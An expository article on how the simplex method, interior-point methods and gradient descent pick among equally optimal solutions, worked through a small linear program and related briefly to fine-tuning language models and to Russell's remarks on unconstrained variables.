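# How Solvers and Gradient Descent Choose Among Equally Optimal Solutions

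## Problems with more than one best answer

Mathematical optimization is the study of how to find the best of a set of allowed choices when a single number measures how good each choice is. An airline that looks for the cheapest way to assign crews to flights has an optimization problem, and so does a laboratory that adjusts a neural network to make as few errors as possible on a set of examples. Such problems often have many equally good solutions, and which one is found depends on the search method. This usually doesn't matter, but it does when the tied solutions differ in something that people care about and that the number does not measure. Language models are an example, because developers first train them on one task and then train them further on another.

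The objective is the number that a method has to maximize or minimize. Its name varies by field. The computer scientist Stuart Russell noted in *If We Succeed* (2022) that control theorists minimize cost functions, statisticians minimize expected loss, and economists maximize utility. The constraints are the conditions that an acceptable choice must meet, and the feasible region is the set of all choices that meet them. The optimal set consists of the feasible choices with the best objective value, and it may contain one choice or infinitely many.

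When the objective and constraints are all linear (weighted sums of the variables, with no squares or products), the problem is a linear program. All points with the same objective value lie on a flat sheet at right angles to the direction in which the objective improves fastest. Solving the problem amounts to sliding the sheet in that direction until any further move would take it off the feasible region. The textbook chapter *LP Formulation and Geometry* sorts the outcomes into four cases. The region may be empty, or the sheet may slide forever, in which case no best value exists. The sheet may last touch the region at a single corner, which is then the only solution. Or it may last touch the region along a whole edge or face, and then every point there is optimal.

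### A rectangle of solutions

The following small linear program belongs to the last of those cases, and later sections return to it:

$$\text{maximize } x+y \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+y\le 1,\quad x\ge 0,\quad y\ge 0,\quad 0\le z\le 1.$$

The feasible region is a wedge. Its base is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the x and y directions, and it extends one unit in the z direction. The first constraint keeps x + y from exceeding 1, and the point (1, 0, 0) satisfies every constraint and reaches 1, so the best value is 1. A feasible point is therefore optimal exactly when x + y = 1, whatever its z. Written out, the optimal set is

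$$\{(t,\;1-t,\;z) : 0\le t\le 1,\; 0\le z\le 1\},$$

which is a rectangle, the sloping face of the wedge.

Changing z moves a solution around this rectangle without changing the objective, because z does not appear in the formula. Increasing x and decreasing y by the same amount also leaves the objective unchanged, even though both appear in the formula. If s = x + y and d = x − y, the objective is just s, so d is as absent from it as z is. An unmentioned variable is therefore any variable that can change without changing the objective, even if it is a combination of variables that appear in the formula. This matters for neural networks, where no behavior has a variable of its own.

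A selection rule determines which point of the optimal set a method ends at. A modeler can state the rule, for instance by asking for the optimal solution with the smallest z. Otherwise, the rule is implicit in how the method works, and the simplex method, interior-point methods and gradient descent can all end at different points of this rectangle. All of those answers are correct, because the objective value is 1 everywhere on the rectangle.

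Russell introduced the question to AI in a reply to Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the solution may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables.

### Variables that share a constraint

In the example, z has its own limits, but no constraint links it to x or y. If such a constraint is added, the value of z may have to change even though z is not in the objective.

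| Constraint added to the example | Values of z in the optimal set |
|---|---|
| none | anything from 0 to 1 |
| x + y + z ≤ 3/2 | anything from 0 to 1/2 |
| x + y + z ≤ 1 | exactly 0 |
| x + y ≤ z | exactly 1 |

Under the constraint x + y + z ≤ 1, any z above zero lowers the best attainable x + y, so a method that starts at z = 0.8 has to bring it down to 0. Under x + y ≤ z, a larger z allows a larger x + y, so z ends at its maximum. In both cases only one value of z is optimal, so every correct method returns it, whatever its selection rule.

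*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of the shared budget. A state of the world has L attributes, all of which a person values, but the machine's objective rises with only J < L of them. A single resource constraint covers all L attributes, and increasing any attribute uses more of the resource. Each attribute has a lower bound. The paper's first theorem is that if the optimization settles at a point, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lower bound there. If a missing attribute were above its bound, lowering it slightly and using the freed resource to increase an attribute in the objective would raise the objective, so the point would not be optimal.

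Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective, so the optimum sets those two to about 7.1 each and the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1. Setting all four to 5 would give a total of 20. In the simulation, overall value rose at first, then fell as the optimizer moved resources away from the attributes left out of the objective.

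This is a strong result, but it assumes that everything competes for one resource. Where that holds, the problem itself leads to Russell's extremes, whatever method is used. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also note that ending at the lower bound need not be a bad outcome, and they need further conditions to prove a large loss. Their theorem does not apply to z in the original example. Nothing in that problem favors 0 or 1 over 0.4, so whether z ends at an extreme depends entirely on the method.

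### How often ties occur

In theory, a linear program with a randomly chosen objective should almost never have more than one best answer. On a polygon, a tie requires the objective's direction to be exactly perpendicular to an edge. There are finitely many edges and a continuum of directions, so the chance of a tie is zero. The same holds in any number of dimensions. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) includes a proof that when the coefficients of a linear objective come from a distribution with a density, and the feasible region is bounded, the solution is a single corner with probability one. *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* (2014) gives the reasoning in a few lines. For each edge or face that contains more than one point, the objectives that make all of it optimal form a set of lower dimension than the space of all objectives. Each such set has zero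 volume, and so does the union of finitely many of them. *Spontaneous Reaction Silencing in Metabolic Optimization* (2009), a study of metabolic networks, extends the result to unbounded regions, provided that an optimum exists.

Ties are also fragile because a tiny change to the objective can break them. By a 1979 theorem of Mangasarian, which *Modelling the Bid and Ask Prices of Illiquid CDSs* (2014) applies to the pricing of credit derivatives, a solution to a linear problem is unique if and only if it remains a solution after every sufficiently small change to the objective. In the example, replacing x + y with 1.001x + y + 0.001z reduces the rectangle of solutions to the corner (1, 0, 1). Flipping the sign of the last coefficient gives (1, 0, 0) instead. Because the problem is linear, even a negligible coefficient on z moves z all the way to one end of its range.

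Ties arise in practice because modelers don't draw coefficients at random. A modeler who has no view about a variable gives it a coefficient of exactly zero, which a random draw would never produce. Two identical machines get identical coefficients. Some planners only want to know whether any workable schedule exists, so they set the whole objective to zero, which makes every feasible point optimal. Ties are the usual case in the linear programs that software solves while searching for whole-number solutions to problems such as scheduling and routing. They also occur in oil refining. *Characterization of petroleum refinery LP results under conditions of degeneracy* deals with refinery models that have several equally profitable plans and no rule for choosing among them. It develops ways to pick one on business grounds, such as seeing which activities come out ahead after a small change in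 market prices.

### Training as optimization

A neural network is a function that turns an input into an output by means of a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training is the search for good weights. The objective is a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples, and lower is better. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises when that weight increases a little. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the weights a small step against the gradient:

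$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t),$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights after t steps, $L$ for the loss, and $\eta$ for the step size. The starting weights $w_0$ are the initialization.

Unlike in the refinery, ties arise here because the model has more weights than training examples. Researchers call such models overparameterized. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies them, and one case it considers is a linear model with two weights and a single training example, with input (1, 2) and desired output 1. The model's output is $w_1 + 2w_2$, so the loss is zero everywhere on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1/2) and (−99, 50) all fit perfectly. In general, if a linear model with d weights can fit N examples perfectly, its perfect solutions form a flat set with at least d − N dimensions.

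Slightly changing the input or the desired output shifts or tilts the line but does not shrink it to a point, so the tie remains. Replacing the squared error with another loss that reaches zero only at the right output leaves the set of perfect solutions unchanged. The argument from random objectives does not apply, because it concerns linear objectives over regions with corners, and this problem has neither. The line also has no ends, so it is not obvious what an "extreme value" of the weights would mean. The choice therefore depends on the training method's selection rule, which researchers call the implicit bias when it is not written into the objective. Gunasekar and colleagues prove their results for linear models and offer them as a step toward understanding real networks, which are not linear.

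Language models are, in Russell's description, very large networks trained to predict the next word in a sequence. Developers call this first and longest phase of training "pretraining". Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the pretrained weights, usually with much less data and a narrower aim. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reward training, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each a number, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends only on whether the final number in an arithmetic problem is right, then the politeness of the answer and the language of the explanation are unmentioned behaviors, just as z is an unmentioned variable.

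To keep a model from drifting, developers often add a penalty for distance from the reference model, the model as it was before reward training began. A language model assigns probabilities to possible outputs, so the distance has to be one between probability distributions, and the usual measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

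Here p(a) is the probability that the new model gives to output a, and q(a) is the probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are equal. If the reference model splits evenly between two phrasings and the new model uses one of them 90 percent of the time, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It is about 0.51 if the two models switch roles, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, which would be the same in both directions.

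The analogy with z is imperfect because one can change x in the linear program without changing z, whereas a language model uses the same weights to produce both its arithmetic and its tone. An update that improves the arithmetic may also change the tone, even when the score would have been the same without that change. Shared weights could therefore have some of the same effect as the shared constraint in the table above. However, a constraint such as x + y + z ≤ 1 forces z to zero under every method, while a network with more weights than it needs may have many ways to get the arithmetic right, some of which leave the tone unchanged.

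## Why the simplex method stops at a corner

George Dantzig developed the simplex method in the 1940s, and it had no serious rival for solving linear programs until the late 1980s, according to the NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimization. The method starts at a vertex, a corner of the feasible region, and moves along edges to neighboring vertices with better objective values until no neighbor is better. It can ignore points that aren't vertices because, if a linear program has an optimal solution and its feasible region does not contain a complete straight line, at least one optimal solution is a vertex.

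### The fundamental theorem of linear programming

A vertex is a feasible point that does not lie between two other feasible points. That definition is hard to compute with, so solvers use an equivalent one, the basic feasible solution. In a problem with n variables, this is a feasible point where n linearly independent constraints are tight, meaning that they hold with equality. Constraints are linearly independent if no constraint's coefficients are a linear combination of the others'. Because n independent equations in n unknowns have exactly one solution, the tight constraints determine the point.

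Hough (2023) proves in *The Geometry of Linear Programming* that the vertices are exactly the basic feasible solutions. If fewer than n independent constraints are tight at a feasible point, the point can move both ways along some line without changing the left side of any tight constraint. Small enough steps also satisfy the other constraints, so the point lies midway between two feasible points and is not a vertex. Conversely, a basic feasible solution has n independent tight constraints. If each is written as "left side at least right side", the sum of the left sides is smallest at this solution and larger at every other feasible point. If the solution lay between two other feasible points, its sum would be a weighted average of two larger sums, so it could not be the smallest.

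The theorem can be proved by moving from any optimal point to an optimal vertex. If an optimal point is not a vertex, it can move both ways along some line while its tight constraints stay tight. The objective must be constant along that line, because otherwise it would rise in one direction and the point would not be optimal. The point can therefore move without loss until another constraint becomes tight, which must happen in at least one direction because the region contains no complete line. The new constraint is independent of the old ones, because the move changed its left side but not theirs. After at most n such moves, n independent constraints are tight and the point is an optimal vertex. In *Lecture 6*, Wiese and Izycheva (2016) use this kind of move to show that a region without a line has a vertex, and then apply that result to the optimal set.

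In the previous section's example, the objective is x + y, which doesn't depend on z. The walk could start at (0.3, 0.7, 0.4), where only the constraint x + y ≤ 1 is tight. Changing z moves the point to z = 0 or z = 1. Raising either x or y and lowering the other by the same amount then moves it to a corner of the rectangle of solutions. Both steps work in either direction, so the walk can end at any of the four corners.

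The condition about lines is necessary. If x + y ≤ 1 were the only constraint on two variables, the optimal set would be the entire line x + y = 1, which has no vertex. Requiring all variables to be nonnegative rules this out.

### Why vertex solutions have few nonzero variables

Solvers usually rewrite a linear program so that it contains only equations and nonnegative variables. Each inequality gets a slack variable, which measures how far the constraint is from being tight. In the example, the slacks are p = 1 − x − y and q = 1 − z, and the constraints become

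$$x+y+p=1,\qquad z+q=1,\qquad x,y,z,p,q\ge 0.$$

Suppose this form has n variables and m independent equations. A vertex needs n tight constraints. The equations supply m of them, so the other n − m must come from variables that equal zero. At most m variables are therefore nonzero at a vertex. The solver chooses m variables to be basic, sets the others, called nonbasic, to zero, and solves the equations for the basic ones. The set of basic variables is called the basis.

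Here n = 5 and m = 2, which gives ten ways to choose two basic variables. Four fail because both variables come from the same equation. The other six give the six corners of the wedge. By contrast, at (0.3, 0.7, 0.4), inside the optimal rectangle, four of the five variables are nonzero.

This is why vertex solutions are sparse, meaning that most variables are zero. Suppose a farmer mixes feed from 500 ingredients to meet 12 nutritional requirements as cheaply as possible. At least one of the cheapest mixtures uses no more than 12 ingredients. If there are two such mixtures, blending them in equal parts also meets the requirements at the lowest cost, but the blend may use up to 24 ingredients. Optimal solutions that are not vertices therefore need not be as sparse.

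The search is now finite but can still be very large. Hough notes that a cube in n dimensions has only 2n constraints but 2ⁿ corners. The simplex method needs a way to choose which corner to move to next.

### A run on the example

Let v be the list of all variables, A the matrix of coefficients in the equations, and c the list of coefficients in the objective. The matrix B contains the columns of A that belong to the basic variables, and N contains the rest. Solving the equations for the basic variables gives

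$$v_B = B^{-1}b - B^{-1}N\,v_N,$$

and substituting this into the objective gives

$$c^\top v = c_B^\top B^{-1}b + r^\top v_N,\qquad r = c_N-(B^{-1}N)^\top c_B.$$

The entries of r are the reduced costs. The textbook chapter *The Simplex Method* defines a variable's reduced cost as the rate at which the objective changes when that variable increases from zero while the other nonbasic variables stay at zero. This rate includes the effect of the basic variables adjusting to keep the equations true. Because the example maximizes, increasing a variable with a positive reduced cost improves the objective; the sign is reversed in most textbooks, which minimize.

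The simplest starting basis consists of the two slacks. This sets x, y and z to zero, and the run takes a single step:

| | Basic variables | Point (x, y, z) | Objective in terms of the nonbasic variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | p = 1, q = 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 + x + y + 0·z |
| After one step | x = 1, q = 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 − p + 0·y + 0·z |

At the start, x and y each have reduced cost 1, and z has reduced cost 0. Either x or y may enter the basis. Suppose x does. As x increases, p = 1 − x falls and q does not change. When x reaches 1, p reaches zero and x replaces it in the basis, an exchange called a pivot. The objective is now 1 − p, and since p cannot be negative, no feasible point can do better than 1. In general, the method stops when no reduced cost is positive.

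The variable z never entered the basis. It occurs only in the equation z + q = 1, and neither z nor q affects the objective, so whichever of the two is nonbasic has reduced cost zero throughout the run. The method only brings in variables whose reduced cost is positive, so z stays at its starting value of 0. It would also end at 0 if it had no upper limit.

If the starting basis is p and z instead, the run begins at (0, 0, 1) and ends at (1, 0, 1). Many solvers reach the same starting point without a slack for z. They treat 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 as a pair of bounds and let a nonbasic variable rest at either one. If U is the set of nonbasic variables at their upper bounds $u_j$, and $a_j$ is the column of variable j, Maros, in *Phase-2 of Dual Simplex*, gives the basic variables as

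$$v_B = B^{-1}\Big(b-\sum_{j\in U}u_j a_j\Big).$$

In the example, z does not appear in the one remaining equation, so its bound has no effect on x, y or p. *Some Additional Views on the Simplex Method and the Geometry of Constraint Space* (Orchard-Hays, 1976) describes the initial choice of which variables sit at their upper bounds as arbitrary, and z stays at its initial bound in the final solution.

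### What decides among the four optimal corners

The starting basis determines z, and the variable that enters first determines x and y:

| Starting point | If x enters | If y enters |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

A run that starts at one of the four optimal corners can stop there at once, since no reduced cost is positive.

The pivot rule decides which variable enters when several would improve the objective. Dantzig's rule takes the one with the largest rate of improvement. Bland's rule takes the first such variable in the list. The steepest-edge rule, which the NEOS Guide describes as an option in many solvers, takes the one with the greatest improvement per unit of distance along its edge. People choose among these rules for speed or to guarantee that the method finishes, but the rule also breaks ties among optimal solutions.

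In the example, x and y are tied under both Dantzig's rule and the steepest-edge rule, so the solver needs another way to break the tie. A short program in Gleich (2026), *The Primal Simplex Algorithm*, picks the first of the tied variables. Under that convention, listing y before x gives (0, 1, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0).

Changing units can have the same effect. Suppose the modeler measures x in grams instead of kilograms. The objective becomes 0.001x + y, and the constraint becomes 0.001x + y ≤ 1. The problem is the same, but y now has a reduced cost of 1 and x only 0.001. Dantzig's rule brings in y, and the run ends with y = 1 and x = 0.

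In larger problems, it can be extremely hard to predict which optimal solution the method will return. Fearnley and Savani (2014), in *The Complexity of the Simplex Method*, consider a linear program, a starting basis and one variable, and ask whether that variable will be basic in the solution that Dantzig's rule finds. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. By contrast, known algorithms can find some optimal solution efficiently. For the proof, they construct linear programs on which Dantzig's rule simulates a logical circuit that repeatedly processes its own output, and the final basis encodes the circuit's output. The result holds however the rule breaks ties.

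This limits how simple the selection rule can be. If Dantzig's rule always returned the optimal solution nearest the starting point, for example, a computer could predict the result efficiently by calculating that point. Fearnley and Savani's theorem rules out any such shortcut unless every PSPACE problem can be solved efficiently. But the difficulty depends on the pivot rule. *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory* (2014) proves that the path can be predicted efficiently under the shadow-vertex rule.

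### Zero reduced costs and degeneracy

When the run in the example stopped, the objective was 1 − p, so a feasible point is optimal exactly when p = 0. Since p = 0 means x + y = 1, the last line of the calculation describes the whole rectangle of optimal points, even though the method returns only one corner. Dantzig, Orden and Wolfe (1955) proved the general version in *The Generalized Simplex Method for Minimizing a Linear Form Under Linear Inequality Restraints*. Stated for maximization, their result is that a feasible point is optimal exactly when every variable with a negative reduced cost in the final basis is zero there.

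A nonbasic variable with reduced cost zero is therefore a sign of other optimal solutions, and bringing it into the basis usually leads to one. From (1, 0, 0), bringing in z leads to (1, 0, 1), and bringing in y leads to (0, 1, 0). Orchard-Hays gives a procedure for finding all the optimal solutions of a linear program.

The sign is less reliable at a degenerate vertex, where more constraints are tight than the n needed to determine the point. At least one basic variable is then zero. Adding the constraint x + y ≤ z to the example makes the origin degenerate, because four constraints are tight there in three dimensions. Let r now stand for the new slack, z − x − y. The run goes as follows:

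1. The basis is p, q and r, with r = 0. When x tries to enter, any increase would make r negative, so x replaces r in the basis at the value zero. The basis has changed, but the point has not moved.
2. The objective is now z − r. The reduced cost of z has become 1, although its coefficient in the original objective is still zero. So z enters and increases, and x increases with it.
3. At z = 1, p and q reach zero together, and one of them has to leave. The run ends at (1, 0, 1) either way.

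The choice of which variable leaves in the last step affects which reduced costs are zero. If p leaves, the objective is 1 − p, and both y and r have reduced cost zero. Increasing y leads to another optimal corner, (0, 1, 1), but r can't increase because q would immediately become negative. If q leaves instead, the objective is 1 − q − r, so r has reduced cost −1 at the same point. A zero reduced cost therefore doesn't prove that another optimum exists unless the variable can increase. If every nonbasic variable has a negative reduced cost, however, the solution is unique, even at a degenerate vertex.

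Degeneracy can also keep the method from finishing. A series of pivots that change the basis without moving the point may return to an earlier basis and then repeat forever. *The Simplex Method* includes a problem with four variables on which Dantzig's rule cycles in this way, and notes that Bland's rule always terminates. Cycling seems rare. Dantzig and colleagues reported in 1955 that most of the practical problems they had seen were degenerate and that the method had not cycled on any of them.

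### Does optimization prefer corners?

The fundamental theorem, as Gleich (2025) states it in *The Geometry of Simplex Method for Linear Programs*, is that if a linear program has a solution, then "a solution must occur at a vertex". Other points may also be solutions, so the theorem does not show that optimization as such drives variables to extremes. *Week 2 Lecture Notes*, from a course on linear programming, applies the theorem to an objective that is zero everywhere. Every feasible point is then optimal, and the theorem still holds because one of those points is a vertex.

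If there is only one optimum, it is a vertex, whichever method finds it. If several points tie, the simplex method returns a vertex because it visits only vertices. An interior-point method moves through the inside of the feasible region, so it can return a point in the middle of the rectangle. Under the simplex method, z ends up at an extreme value, which fits Russell's remark that optimizers often set unconstrained variables to extreme values, but nothing in the run pushed it there.

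The theorem also applies only to linear objectives. Maximizing −(x − 0.3)² over the same wedge gives x = 0.3, but x is 0 or 1 at every corner, so no corner is optimal. Training a model is also usually a nonlinear problem, often without constraints. The line of perfect solutions in the earlier regression example, for instance, has no corners.

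## Why interior-point methods stop in the middle of the optimal face

Interior-point methods keep every variable strictly positive while they run, so the points they compute never lie on a corner, edge or face of the feasible region. On the rectangle of solutions from the earlier example, the standard methods converge to the middle, (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). The original objective doesn't depend on z, so the simplex method left z at 0 or 1. Interior-point methods add a term that depends on z, and this term moves z to 1/2.

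### The logarithmic barrier and the central path

The added term is the logarithmic barrier, the sum of the logarithms of all the variables, slacks included. It falls without limit as any variable approaches zero. For a linear program with n nonnegative variables v, equations Av = b and objective coefficients c, the barrier problem is

$$\text{maximize } c^\top v+\mu\sum_{i=1}^n \ln v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad Av=b,$$

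where μ > 0 sets the weight of the barrier. McCormick and Witzgall (1997), in *Limits of SUMT Trajectories in Convex Programming*, trace the idea to the economist Ragnar Frisch. The barrier problem has exactly one solution for each μ if some feasible point has all its variables positive and the optimal set of the original problem is bounded. As μ shrinks to zero, these solutions trace a curve called the central path.

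In the example, the slacks are p = 1 − x − y and q = 1 − z, so the barrier problem is to maximize

$$x+y+\mu\,\big(\ln x+\ln y+\ln z+\ln p+\ln q\big).$$

Only ln z + ln(1 − z) involves z, and this sum is largest at z = 1/2, whatever μ is. By symmetry x = y, and setting the derivative to zero gives 1 + μ/x = μ/(1 − 2x). The positive solution is

$$x=y=\frac{1-3\mu+\sqrt{1+2\mu+9\mu^2}}{4}.$$

| μ | x = y | p | z |
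|---|---|---|---|
| tends to infinity | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.268 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 0.459 | 0.082 | 1/2 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 1/2 |
| tends to 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The analytic center of a region is the point that maximizes the product of its constraints' slacks, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. For very large μ the objective hardly matters, so the path begins near (1/3, 1/3, 1/2), the analytic center of the whole wedge. It ends at the analytic center of the optimal rectangle.

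If z had no upper limit, this example would have no central path, because ln z could grow indefinitely without worsening the objective. The simplex method does not require an upper limit on z.

### Dual slacks and the condition that defines the path

At the solution of the barrier problem, no small move that respects the equations can improve the objective to first order. The gradient of the barrier objective must therefore be a combination of the rows of A. If u lists the multipliers in that combination, one for each equation, then

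$$c_i+\frac{\mu}{v_i}=(A^\top u)_i\qquad\text{for every } i.$$

The quantity $s_i=(A^\top u)_i-c_i$ is the dual slack of variable i, and the equation becomes

$$v_i\,s_i=\mu\qquad\text{for every } i.$$

A dual slack is a reduced cost with its sign reversed, except that the multipliers here come from the barrier and not from a basis. The multipliers are also the variables of a second linear program, the dual, which is to minimize b·u while keeping all dual slacks nonnegative. For any feasible v and u, the dual objective exceeds the original one by

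$$b^\top u-c^\top v=v^\top s\ \ge 0.$$

This difference is the duality gap. Since it cannot be negative, no feasible point can have an objective value above b·u, and a gap of zero proves that both solutions are optimal. On the central path the gap equals nμ, where n is the number of variables. In the example, n is 5, and at μ = 0.1, x + y is 0.918 and b·u is 1.418, so the gap is 0.5. The objective value at any point on the path is therefore at most nμ from the best value.

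### Why the path ends at the analytic center

The gap goes to zero, so the path approaches the optimal set, but this doesn't determine which point in the set it approaches. According to McCormick and Witzgall, Nimrod Megiddo observed that the limit is the analytic center, and other researchers then proved it. The proof below follows *Central Path Art* (Catteau, Glancy and colleagues, 2025).

Let v and s be the variables and dual slacks on the path at some μ, and let $\bar v$ and $\bar s$ belong to any optimal solutions of the original problem and the dual. Both v and $\bar v$ satisfy the equations, so $A(v-\bar v)=0$. The difference $s-\bar s$ equals $A^\top(u-\bar u)$, which is a combination of the rows of A. The two differences are therefore orthogonal:

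$$(v-\bar v)^\top(s-\bar s)=0.$$

Expanding the product, and using v·s = nμ and $\bar v\cdot\bar s=0$, gives $\bar v\cdot s+v\cdot\bar s=n\mu$. Dividing by μ and using $v_is_i=\mu$ turns this into a sum of ratios:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\bar v_i}{v_i}+\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\bar s_i}{s_i}=n.$$

The corner (1, 0, 0) provides a check at μ = 0.1. At this corner, x and q equal 1 and the other variables are zero, so the variables contribute 1/0.459 + 1/0.5. The only positive dual slack at the optimum is that of p, which equals 1 there and 1.218 on the path, so it contributes 1/1.218. The sum is 2.18 + 2 + 0.82 = 5.

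None of the ratios is negative, so none can exceed n. If a variable equals 1 in some optimal solution, it never falls below 1/n on the path. This bound alone keeps z away from both ends of its range in the example.

As μ goes to zero, the path's points remain bounded, so they accumulate at some optimal pair v*, s*. With this pair as $\bar v,\bar s$ in the sum, every ratio with a positive numerator tends to 1 and every other ratio is zero, so v* and s* together have exactly n positive entries. Because v*ᵢs*ᵢ = 0 for each i, v*ᵢ and s*ᵢ cannot both be positive, so exactly one of them is positive for every i.

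Now let B be the set of indices where v* is positive, and $n_B$ their number. Keep s* and let $\bar v$ be any other optimal solution. Outside B, s* is positive, so $\bar v$ must be zero there. In the limit, the dual slacks account for $n-n_B$ of the total, which leaves

$$\sum_{i\in B}\frac{\bar v_i}{v^*_i}=n_B.$$

These ratios have an average of 1. The geometric mean of nonnegative numbers is at most their arithmetic mean, so their product is at most 1:

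$$\prod_{i\in B}\bar v_i\ \le\ \prod_{i\in B}v^*_i.$$

So v* maximizes the product of the variables that can be positive on the optimal face, which makes it the analytic center. The two means are equal only if all the ratios are equal, which here means each ratio is 1, so no other optimal solution attains the maximum. The path therefore has no other accumulation point and converges to v*.

In the example, B contains x, y, z and q. On the rectangle, where x = t and y = 1 − t, the product of all four is t(1 − t)z(1 − z). It is 1/16 at the center, about 0.05 at (0.3, 0.7, 0.4), and zero along all four edges.

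The end of the path is also much easier to predict than the result of the simplex method under Dantzig's rule. A computer can predict it by finding the optimal face and maximizing a concave function on it, which known algorithms do efficiently, so it doesn't need to trace the path.

### Strict complementarity

For every index, at least one of the variable and its dual slack is zero at any pair of optimal primal and dual solutions. This property is called complementarity, and it is strict if exactly one of the two is zero at every index. The counting step in the proof shows that the central path always ends at a strictly complementary pair.

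Simplex solutions often lack this property. At (1, 0, 0), y and z are both zero, and so are their dual slacks. At the center, a variable's dual slack is zero if the variable is positive in some optimal solution, and positive if the variable is zero in all of them.

That removes an ambiguity from the degenerate example in the previous section, which had the extra constraint x + y ≤ z with slack r. The reduced cost of r was 0 or −1 at the same point, depending on the final basis. The two bases correspond to the two ends of the dual optimal set, a line segment. The central path instead ends at dual slacks of 1/3 for p and 2/3 for each of q and r. Because these are all positive, p, q and r are zero in every optimal solution. Since x and y have zero dual slacks, the path ends at x = y = 1/2 and z = 1.

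### From the path to an algorithm

Software follows the path only approximately. It takes Newton steps, each of which solves a linear approximation to the conditions that define the path, and it aims for smaller and smaller values of μ. The standard estimate is that the number of steps needed to shrink the gap by some factor grows at most in proportion to √n times the logarithm of that factor (Allamigeon, Dadush and colleagues, 2022, *Interior point methods are not worse than Simplex*).

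The gap can shrink to zero without the points converging. In the example, z could keep moving back and forth between 0.3 and 0.7. Gonzaga and Tapia (1992), in *On the Convergence of the Mizuno-Todd-Ye Algorithm to the Analytic Center*, note that researchers in the area had come to use "convergence" for the gap alone. Several early proofs of fast convergence assumed that the points converged.

Zhang and Tapia (1991), in *On the Convergence of Interior-Point Methods to the Center*, proved that, under mild conditions, if the points of a primal-dual method converge, they converge to the center. Tapia, Zhang and Ye (1995), in *On the convergence of the iteration sequence in primal-dual interior-point methods*, found conditions under which the points do converge. But according to Gonzaga and Tapia, the two sets of conditions were not completely compatible, so together the results did not establish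 convergence to the center.

Gonzaga and Tapia settled it for an algorithm by Mizuno, Todd and Ye. The algorithm measures its deviation from the path by comparing each product $v_is_i$ with the average product $\bar\mu=v^\top s/n$:

$$\delta=\Big\|\Big(\frac{v_1s_1}{\bar\mu}-1,\ \dots,\ \frac{v_ns_n}{\bar\mu}-1\Big)\Big\|.$$

It alternates between two kinds of step:

1. The predictor is a Newton step toward μ = 0. The algorithm follows it only as far as δ stays below a fixed limit α.
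2. The corrector is a Newton step toward the point of the path at the current average product. It reduces δ to at most α²/√2, which is about 0.007 if α is 0.1.

Near the optimal face, the predictor step changes the variables by an amount proportional to μ, so it has less and less effect on the final position in the face. The corrector step is almost a Newton step toward the analytic center. Gonzaga and Tapia prove that each round reduces the distance to the center by at least a fifth, until the distance falls below a bound that shrinks to zero. Both the predictor points and the corrector points therefore converge to the center.

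In the example, z and q have the same dual slack, so a predictor step, which improves x + y, leaves z unchanged however long the step is. Only the corrector, which keeps the algorithm near the path, changes z. If z is 0.52, the corrector moves it nearly all the way to 1/2.

Convergence to the center also has practical uses. Gonzaga and Tapia mention that methods for classifying organizations as efficient or inefficient need a solution away from the boundary of the optimal set. A newer algorithm by Allamigeon and colleagues finishes at an exact optimum near the analytic centers of both optimal faces and outputs a certificate of this.

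### The center depends on how the constraints are written

The analytic center belongs to a list of constraints, and not to the set of points that satisfy them. McCormick and Witzgall point out that adding a redundant constraint, one that excludes no points, can move it. In the example, x and y stay at 1/2 under all of the following changes, but z moves:

| Constraints that limit z on the optimal face | Product to maximize | z at the center |
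|---|---|---|
| z ≥ 0, z ≤ 1 | z(1 − z) | 1/2 |
| z ≥ 0, z ≤ 1 stated twice | z(1 − z)² | 1/3 |
| z ≥ 0 stated twice, z ≤ 1 | z²(1 − z) | 2/3 |
| z ≥ 0, z ≤ 1, z ≤ 2 | z(1 − z)(2 − z) | 0.42 |
| z ≥ 0, z ≤ 1, x + y + z ≤ 3/2 | z(1 − z)(1/2 − z) | 0.21 |

When z ≤ 1 appears k times in the model, the center is at z = 1/(k + 1). A modeler who lists the same limit in two tables of a large model can therefore change the answer even though the problem is the same. In the last row, the extra constraint does shrink the optimal set, to 0 ≤ z ≤ 1/2. The center is still not at the midpoint of that range, because the limit z ≤ 1 contributes a factor even though no optimal point reaches it.

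Repeating a constraint that is tight on the whole optimal face does not move the endpoint. If x + y ≤ 1 appears twice, the path changes but still ends at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), since p is not in the product. In a similar example from McCormick and Witzgall, three constraints are tight along an optimal edge where two would be enough, and the path still ends at the edge's midpoint.

Units do not matter either. Measuring x in grams instead of kilograms changed the corner that Dantzig's rule returned, but it only adds a constant to the ln x term in the barrier. Catteau and colleagues prove more generally that an invertible change of coordinates maps the old problem's central path to the new problem's.

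### Weighted paths and affine scaling

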